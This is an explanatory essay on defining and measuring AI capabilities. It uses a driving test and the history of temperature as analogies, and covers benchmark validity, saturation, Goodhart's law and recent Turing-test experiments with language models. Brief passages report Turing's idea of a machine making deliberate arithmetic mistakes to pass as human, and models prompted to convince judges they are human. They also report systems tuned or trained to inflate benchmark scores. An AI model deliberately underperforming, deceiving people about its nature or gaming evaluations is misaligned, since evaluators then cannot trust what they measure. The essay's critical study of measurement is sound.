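# Defining and measuring AI capabilities while the capabilities change

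## What it takes to define and measure a capability

An AI capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as repairing a faulty computer program with a specified budget, tools and instructions. Companies want to know which capabilities a system has before they buy it, and governments want to know before they regulate it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item.

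Reasoning is a construct, meaning a general quality that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that reasoning, unlike length, has no definite metric, so a benchmark can measure it only indirectly, through tasks that seem to require it.

The systems also change while people are measuring them. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, systems passed the human level within eighteen months, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. The pace has since picked up. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a benchmark expected to stay hard for years can stop distinguishing between the best systems within months of release. Anyone who defines a capability today will soon be applying that definition to systems they had not seen when they wrote it.

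### From construct to conclusion: a driving test

Great Britain's driving test has all the parts of a benchmark and is easier to picture. The construct is the ability to drive safely without supervision. An examiner can't see that ability, only particular turns, stops and reversals, so the test needs an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure that measures it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations for measuring it (*Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009).

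*What happens during the test*, the government's guide for candidates, describes the items in the driving test. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres, answers two vehicle safety questions, drives for about 40 minutes in traffic, carries out one of three reversing exercises, and follows a sat nav or road signs for part of the drive. *Driving test faults and your result* gives the scoring rule. The examiner classes each mistake as a dangerous, serious or ordinary driving fault, and passes anyone who makes no dangerous or serious faults and no more than 15 ordinary ones. The practical conclusion from a pass is that the candidate may drive alone immediately.

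Something can go wrong at every step. The test includes no motorways, though the licence covers them. The limit of 15 faults is a choice, and some learners who pass now would fail if it were 10. A good driver may also fail because she is nervous. Her result is an understatement, meaning that it shows less ability than she has. The opposite error, an overstatement, occurs when a learner passes because he knows the streets around the test centre but cannot cope on other roads.

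AI benchmarks follow the same chain. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the example of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items are the word problems, and its scoring rule gives credit when the system's short answer exactly matches the right one. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating the scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general. The test is the same in both cases, but the second conclusion covers more than the items test.

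### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct it is meant to measure. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of it. The concept conflicts with a literal reading of Bridgman. Asking whether a driving test is valid assumes that the test could be wrong about safe driving, which is impossible if safe driving is defined as whatever the test measures.

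A test has content validity if its items cover the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to test (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). The missing motorways are a gap in content validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast what happens outside the test. For drivers the obvious outcome is crashes, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether test results predict them. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, this is because people who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so nobody can compare their crashes with those of people who pass. British researchers instead compared successful candidates who had no faults with those who had some minor faults, and found no difference in crashes over the first six months.

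*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) reports on 20,822 newly licensed drivers aged 17 to 24 in Australia. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65). The two countries' tests differ, so the findings don't strictly conflict. Together they suggest that a driving test can identify a small group at high risk, which is all a pass mark requires, but reveals little about the differences among ordinary successful candidates that a ranking would need.

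Researchers can also compare tests with one another. Two tests of the same construct should rank systems in roughly the same order, and tests of different constructs should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark meant to detect social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The paper also found that the scoring method affected how closely benchmarks agreed. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to grade the answers predicted their agreement better than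 whether they shared a concept.

They acknowledge that this kind of comparison has a limit. When two reasoning benchmarks give conflicting results, one of them may be bad, or each may rest on a different but sensible idea of reasoning. Telling these cases apart requires a precise definition, and precise definitions are scarce. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

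### Ceiling and saturation

Even a valid benchmark can saturate, which happens when the best systems all score near its ceiling and the scores no longer distinguish between them. The ceiling is the highest score a system could earn by honest and correct work, and it is below 100% when some items are faulty. If the answer key to a 100-question exam has five errors, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 95, and one who scores 99 has probably seen the key.

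Esposito and Zhang put the mechanism into a small formula. The power of an item to separate the best systems is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the item, c is the capability of the best systems, and φ is a function with a single peak at zero. An item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to what they can just manage. If it is much easier, they all solve it; if it is much harder, they all fail. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how predictable the item has become, for instance because its answer was in the data on which a system trained. That is contamination, and at z = 1 the item carries no information at all. As c rises while the items stay the same, the easy items drop out first.

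The formula is an assumption about how items behave and was not fitted to data, but its shape is hard to dispute. It also shows why a few faulty items can matter so much. Suppose the leading systems all solve the same 90 items out of 100. Only the other ten can distinguish between them, and if the answer key is wrong for five of those, half of the items that could separate the systems add only noise.

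### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The Driving Standards Agency, which then ran the British driving test, used to publish every test centre's routes online, so candidates could rehearse them. It withdrew the routes in October 2010. In the agency's *Real driving experience for learners* (2010), the road safety minister, Mike Penning, said that learning routes by rote was not the way to become a safe and independent driver. All the theory test's questions were also public until January 2012, when, according to *Better testing for better drivers* (2012), the agency stopped using published questions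 so that candidates could no longer just memorise the correct answers.

The law covers several different mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, following the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- **Regressional.** The measure and the goal are only partly correlated, so whoever selects on the measure alone gets less of the goal than the scores promise. A basketball team that drafts players purely by height will pass over better ones.
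- **Extremal.** Heavy optimisation leads into a range where the correlation no longer holds. Good drivers check their mirrors often, but a learner who checks them every second isn't watching the road.
- **Causal.** The measure goes along with the goal without producing it. Well-practised learners tend to arrive relaxed, and a sedative would relax a beginner without supplying the practice.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the measure, like an instructor, paid per pass, who teaches nothing except the local route.

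*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) names three ways in which AI developers end up pursuing a benchmark score instead of the ability it is meant to measure: they train on public data that contains the test questions, report scores selectively, or tune a system to the preferences of the people who rate its answers. This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues note that when a whole field works to raise its scores on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit the benchmark. The result is much the same as if the systems had seen the questions.

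### A fixed definition or an open one

Secret routes and fresh questions protect the test items, but they don't update an outdated definition. Drivers took to sat navs, but the test didn't include them until December 2017. *Driving test changes* (2017), from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which now runs the test, explains that most candidates began to follow one then. Since a further revision in November 2025, examiners may let candidates find their own way for the whole drive, and they ask for an emergency stop in one test in seven, down from one in three. In *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), DVSA maintains that the core skills are the same. A learner replied under the announcement that the new weighting amounts to a new syllabus, because months of practice no longer match it. Both have a point. The construct is unchanged, but the operational definition is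 different, so a pass in 2026 doesn't certify quite the same thing as a pass in 2009.

Anyone who measures an AI capability must choose whether to fix its definition in advance or revise it along the way. A fixed definition keeps scores comparable, so if systems rise from 40% to 60% on the same items under the same rule, they have become better at something. But it can include only what people foresaw when they wrote it. No definition of an empirical concept settles every case that may arise, a fact for which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the term "open texture". If people can revise the definition, they can include an ability that nobody expected, but they can also change the definition to reach the verdict they want.

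*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how the field began without an agreed definition of "intelligence", and how what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once been hard for them. Such a shift can be honest, because people may discover that a task needed less intelligence than they had supposed. They may also not want to concede that the systems are intelligent, and an outside observer would see the same shift in either case.

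A fixed definition of a capability can understate what AI systems can do because it misses new abilities, and an open definition can overstate it because enthusiasts can stretch the definition. Each kind can also err in the opposite direction. A firm that wants to know whether AI systems can do bookkeeping could, for example, fix the definition as a set of 200 written exercises with an answer key, or leave it open and ask a panel of accountants each year to apply their current standard of competent bookkeeping.

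| | Overstatement | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed definition** (200 exercises) | The exercises are online, and a system trained on them. It scores 98% but can't make sense of a box of real receipts. | A new system can trace a fraud through three years of accounts. No exercise calls for that, so it scores the same as an older system that can't. |
| **Open definition** (yearly panel) | After an impressive demonstration, the panel decides that work which an accountant has to correct still counts as bookkeeping, and declares the system competent. | A system reconciles accounts without an error. The panel decides that reconciling was only ever clerical work and that real bookkeeping means advising the owner. |

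The errors in the top row are easier to catch. Anyone can write new exercises with different numbers, or add one about fraud, and check the results. The panel's errors are harder to prove because its new definition might be better. Advice may really be the most important part of the job. An outsider can ask the panel to announce and explain each revision before it sees the next system's work, and to try the old and new definitions on the same cases. The driving agency did something similar before it added independent driving in 2010, when it published research showing that, with careful route design, the new section had no significant effect on pass rates. This is some evidence that the old and new tests are comparable, though equal pass rates don't guarantee that the same people pass.

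## Temperature: a quantity measured before it was understood

Thermometers have been revised far more than the driving test, yet hardly anyone doubts that a thermometer from 1750 and one from today measure the same thing. The early makers had no theory of what temperature was. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people learned to measure it anyway. Researchers who want to measure human or artificial minds now cite the case as encouragement.

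### From sensation to fixed points

The skin is the oldest instrument for judging temperature, but it is inconsistent. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube in which a fluid visibly expands as it warms, avoids this problem. It has no numbers, so it can show only which of two things is hotter. People trusted thermoscopes because the results mostly agreed with what they felt, and then trusted them over the skin where the two conflicted.

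A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists 22 proposals for fixed points from about 1600 to 1771. They include melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standards, without reference to anyone else's.

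Melting ice and boiling water eventually became the standard fixed points for thermometers, although water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then didn't boil until it reached 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which stayed close to 100°C even when the water below was hotter. A century later, John Aitken found that the steam's temperature was steady only because ordinary air is full of dust, which helps steam condense. The boiling point was therefore a stable reference partly by luck, because water normally contains air, air normally contains dust, and nobody had thought to filter the dust out.

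### The circle

Once a maker has marked 0 and 100 on the tube, the degrees in between are still missing. The obvious method is to divide the distance into 100 equal parts. But thermometers with different liquids then agree at the ends and disagree in the middle, as these readings from the NYU notes show:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
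| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. Anyone who tries to find out which one runs into a circle:

1. The aim is to know the temperature, which nobody can observe directly.
2. What people can observe is the height of the liquid, so they infer the temperature from that.
3. The inference needs a law connecting the two, for example that equal rises in temperature produce equal rises in height.
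4. To test the law, someone would have to compare heights with true temperatures, and for that they need a thermometer they already trust.

In 1772, De Luc tried to test thermometer fluids against a temperature he could calculate without a thermometer. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should produce a mixture halfway between the two. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between those points, a mixture that should have been at 40 measured 38.6 with a mercury thermometer, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

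De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton argued that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that it was lower. To settle the disagreement, they would have needed to measure how much heat water takes up at each temperature, which again requires a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which was less demanding than showing that any of them was right. If two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, they can't both be right, whatever temperature may be. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass expands too. Where an air thermometer showed 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal showed 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass showed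 354°C. Air thermometers passed, as two that Regnault filled to quite different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

Regnault only had to assume that a body has one temperature at a time. With so weak an assumption, his test could rule thermometers out but couldn't prove that air expands evenly. If two types of thermometer had each given consistent readings, but the readings had differed between types, he would have had no way to choose between them.

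### Kelvin's scale and repeated correction

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked with Regnault and wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He found it in the theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work, and gives up the remainder, Q₂, to a cold body. The ratio of the two amounts depends only on how hot the bodies are, so it can define their temperatures:

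T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Such an engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give up about 273 joules of heat for every 373 it took in. If the two temperatures are set 100 degrees apart, ice must melt at about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists used ordinary gas thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal, and corrected the thermometers with the results. They could then repeat the measurement with the corrected thermometers. Until 2019 the kelvin, the unit of this scale, was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist. Since then an international agreement has fixed the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so physicists now have to measure the temperature that used to define the unit.

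Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and use what they learn to correct the standard. The NYU notes give a small example from Daniel Fahrenheit's work on mixtures. The vessel's own temperature affects the result, so it should start at the temperature of the mixture, which the experimenter doesn't yet know. The experimenter can start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture, reset the vessel to that reading and repeat, with a smaller error each time.

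So the circularity is harmless if repeating the process reduces the errors. This isn't guaranteed, and nobody can check the result directly against the truth. Chang therefore judges progress by other signs, such as consistency, precision and the range of cases a standard covers. He also requires each new standard to agree with the old one over most of its range, because otherwise there would be no reason to call it a measure of the same thing.

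### Operations, open texture and explication

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that two sets of measuring operations amount to two concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. On a strict reading of this view, these instruments never all measured the same thing. Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, which broke all the known gauges, so he had to keep devising new ones. He allowed two operations to share a name if their results agreed wherever both could be used, but only as a convenience.

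The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of temperature would then multiply endlessly, when science aims at a simple and unified account. Agreement between numbers also means little without an idea of why they should agree. *Operationism again* gives the example of a person whose temperature and waist measurement both happen to be 37. The history of temperature supports Hempel. Regnault could conclude that mercury thermometers made of crystal glass overstated high temperatures, whereas a strict operationalist could conclude only that they measured something else. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula, taken out of context, went too far.

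His caution is still useful when a test keeps its name but its contents change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always preserve the scale of the old ones. Unless someone has tested the same systems on both versions, scores from the two may be no more comparable than the two 37s.

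Waismann's idea of open texture explains why a list of operations can't settle a concept's meaning permanently. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Past use of the word doesn't determine whether this substance is gold. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more precise rule can remove. We can agree on a height at which a man counts as tall, but we can't write rules for possibilities that haven't occurred to us. The word "boiling" was adequate until De Luc removed the air from his water and had to distinguish six kinds of behaviour, from hissing to explosion.

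A definition can succeed despite open texture. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, which seems like a better account of the same concept. But Waismann also listed intelligence among the interesting concepts that can't be neatly defined, and it may have no equivalent of the atomic number.

Rudolf Carnap took a more practical approach to such concepts, called explication, which replaces an unclear concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one, fruitful in stating laws, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. One of his models was temperature, which progressed from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees". The new concept can be less similar to the old one if that serves the other aims, as when biologists stopped counting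 whales as fish. Carnap also allowed a concept to have several explications at once, so "intelligence" could have one exact replacement for hiring decisions and another for safety rules.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that imprecise language often caused the original problem. His answer is convincing for temperature, because the exact concept kept most everyday judgements of hot and cold and explained far more. An AI benchmark score labelled "reasoning" is exact, but at first nobody has shown that it fits most everyday judgements of reasoning or explains more than they do.

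### Is intelligence like temperature?

Psychologists drew this comparison before AI researchers did. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, describes optimists who concede that present scales of depression or reading comprehension only rank people. They argue that thermoscopes also only ranked things, and that no quantity in the history of science started out with proper units. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) applies the idea to AI, suggesting that a scale can start from reference points familiar to people, as thermometry did with freezing and boiling water. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also takes the history of physical measurement as a guide, and finds that AI tests are often improvised and lack a coherent theory. Thermometers in Halley's day had the same faults, so these are no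 reason to give up on measuring AI.

Temperature turned out to be a quantity, but intelligence may not be one. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell separates two tasks that psychologists tend to merge. One is to show that an attribute is quantitative, so that a step from 10 to 20 is as large as a step from 20 to 30. The other is to build a procedure that assigns the numbers. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he charged that psychologists had built procedures without seriously testing whether mental attributes are quantities, and had adopted a special definition of measurement that hid the omission.

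Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that this was a fair point about classical test theory, which works with total scores, but largely irrelevant to item response theory, which models the chance that a person with a given ability solves an item of a given difficulty. In his rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell said he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. That distinction matters for AI because researchers now fit the same kind of model to benchmark results to obtain a latent scale, a single number line for ability. Fitting such a model doesn't by itself show that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in ability.

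Michell later argued that abilities can't be quantities. His example was a scale of independence in old age, which tracks the loss of abilities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. These losses differ in kind, so it makes no sense to ask whether one is twice as large as another. He thought the same of mathematical ability, because hard problems require different knowledge and strategies from easy ones, not just more of the same.

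Larroulet Philippi objects that if ability is only the set of things someone can do, it doesn't even provide a ranking. Suppose one AI system can repair programs but misreads charts, and another reads charts but can't repair programs. Neither set includes the other, so neither system is ahead. But by an ability, psychometricians usually mean an underlying property that explains the performances, much as temperature explains why mercury rises. Medieval scholars also denied that heat could be a quantity, because two hot bodies put together don't make a greater heat, and they were wrong. Still, he places the burden of proof on those who are optimistic about measuring human attributes. He argues that researchers can legitimately posit a hidden quantity only as part of a search for the laws that govern it, and for most human attributes they have no detailed quantitative theories of that kind.

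Kelvin could define temperature without relying on mercury or air because the laws of thermodynamics connected it with heat and work. *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a review of Chang's book, warns that the thermometer makers already had most of the big regularities they needed, so their history is a poor guide to finding missing ones. AI researchers have begun to tie ability to outside quantities, such as the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares this approach with a similar framework for reading. Computing power is another candidate, but the audit of forecasting evidence found few records that contained both a system's capabilities and the resources behind it.

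People may also disagree about what "intelligence" should mean. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) accepts Chang's account for temperature but doubts that it applies to quality of life, whose meaning nobody can standardise. Intelligence is probably harder to standardise than temperature but easier than quality of life. If benchmark designers do standardise it, they may hide their own mistakes. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a benchmark's theoretical commitments determine what researchers can recognise as progress and which limitations they never see. Regnault found the fault in mercury thermometers because their readings disagreed, but benchmarks that all rest on the same idea of intelligence could share a fault and still agree.

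The most serious difference comes from Goodhart's law. When physicists adopted the air thermometer, hot bodies didn't change in response, but developers train AI systems towards a popular benchmark. Regnault's method can detect some of this training. Researchers can write two sets of items to the same specification and keep one secret. If a system does much better on the public set, its developers have probably trained it on those questions. But if they have trained it intensively on that general type of question, both scores will rise and the comparison won't reveal the training.

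## The imitation game: a test that was passed and then set aside

The most famous test of machine intelligence checks only whether people can tell a machine from a human being, without treating intelligence as a quantity. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when only a few digital computers were working. In 2025 two researchers reported that machines had passed a controlled version of the test, but they did not conclude that the machines could think.

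### The game and two predictions

Turing first described the game without a machine. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, the machine pretends to be human, and the other player is a person of either sex.

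Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He feared that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a machine doesn't need to look human, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. His imaginary player pauses for 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

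Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing's 70% figure was a forecast, but people have often treated it as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading used it to announce that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) objects that Turing's scoring rule was to compare the machine with the man in the original game. Turing also said in a 1952 BBC broadcast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance in a harder game with no questions barred (quoted by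 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, IEEE Spectrum).

### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

Whether it is fair to dismiss a pass depends on what Turing meant the test to be. A text by the philosopher Ned Block, used in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, describes it as a definition of intelligence. Intelligence would then be whatever the test detects, as in Bridgman's account of concepts. But Turing said in the broadcast that he didn't want to define thinking. He also conceded in his paper that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game, which would be impossible if thinking meant winning it.

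He added that this possibility needn't trouble us if some machine does play the game well, and he called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". That sounds as if a pass would be enough to show thinking, but a failure would prove little. Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This comparison suggests a weaker reading, in which a pass is evidence of thinking but not proof. An examiner treats good answers as evidence of understanding, and changes her mind if she finds out that someone leaked the questions.

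If winning the game defines thinking, a critic who denies that a winning machine thinks is talking about something else. If winning is a sufficient condition for thinking, the critic needs an example of something that could win without thinking. If winning is evidence of thinking, the critic needs only a better explanation of how this particular machine won. Turing's wording best fits the sufficient condition, though he may not have meant it to be read so strictly. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, quotes a friend who remembered Turing reading passages of the paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

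### Block's lookup table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), supplied the counterexample. He first made the test harder to attack. Human judges can fall for a simple program, and they can also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. So he removed the judge and supposed that we could say directly which replies are sensible. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. He described a machine that has this capacity:

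1. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B.
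4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence, and continues like this until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that always replies sensibly, but concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how the system produces it.

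The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table, and Block himself calculates how large it would be. English has roughly 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the table needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point in the 1952 broadcast, saying that a search through stored material might take "thousands of millions of years".

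Block answers that a claim about the concept of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so his machine need only be logically possible. He suggests ways to shrink it, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion. A defender of the test could add a rule that the machine must not rely on an explosive search. Block replies that this rule concerns the machine's inner workings, so adding it concedes his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour alone is enough to disqualify it.

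Block's argument seems to me to succeed against a definition, and against a sufficient condition meant to hold in every possible world.

Even if a pass is only evidence, the size of the table matters because it rules out one explanation of any real machine's success. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that later passed, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is far too few to store a table of whole conversations, so the model must produce its replies in some other way, which could still involve simple tricks. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looks for keywords and turns them into questions. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

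### Machines pass

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

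Some of the models received only a minimal prompt, with some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, so random guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

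| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could mean that the interrogators weren't trying. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and the interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games. Turing's first prediction was also modest, since a program from the 1960s came within seven points of meeting it, at least with these interrogators.

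Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped people identify ELIZA as a machine but not the language models.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. They set no time limit, and in 37 games all but one of the interrogators identified the machine. Their prompt asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors rather than an introverted teenager's slang. The model, prompt and time limit all differed from those in San Diego, so nobody can tell which of them changed the result.

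A Finnish experiment makes the time limit a less likely explanation. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training. In their final verdicts, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Many judges assumed that a machine couldn't write colloquial Finnish. In 23 exchanges they treated colloquial language as a sign of a human, and were right in only two.

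The Finnish result is weaker than it looks. With so few games, it is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment had no equivalent of ELIZA to show that the judges could detect a poor imitator, and the software gave the model the length of the human's answer. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out for themselves what that would take. But the model in the Finnish experiment wrote its own persona prompt, so at least one newer model apparently can.

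### The AI effect

Anyone who says that a machine thinks can still expect to be contradicted, so Turing's second prediction has done worse than his first. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence, and Bergen said that the pass "forces us to rethink what it measures".

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this pattern, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Three widely quoted remarks about it make different points. Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, told *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand a piece of AI, they call it just computation. The third remark, by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is usually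 quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a version that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* helped to spread. In his CV, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore can't accept that a machine or an animal has any.

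Turing had noticed the reaction Brooks described. He wrote in 1950 that explaining how a machine does something rarely impresses people, because they think the method, which must be mechanical, "is really rather base".

Chess is the standard example. Turing's earliest version of the test, in 1948, was restricted to chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics objected that it had relied on brute force, searching through huge numbers of moves without understanding the game. Because Deep Blue could only play chess, its win gave people good reason to stop believing that playing at that level required broad intelligence, but no reason to deny that Deep Blue was good at chess.

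### Bad faith or learning

The argument that the revisions were made in bad faith starts with how regularly they favour humans. Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, including falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream, and he noted that they usually offered no support. When a machine does one of these things, a critic can simply move to the next. There is also a double standard. We judge from ordinary conversation that other people think, without examining their brains. If neuroscientists completely explained a grandmaster's thinking, nobody would say that she had never been thinking, so it is odd to count an explanation against a machine. Turing suspected that the real motive was a wish to believe that humans are superior, and that this wish was probably strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most.

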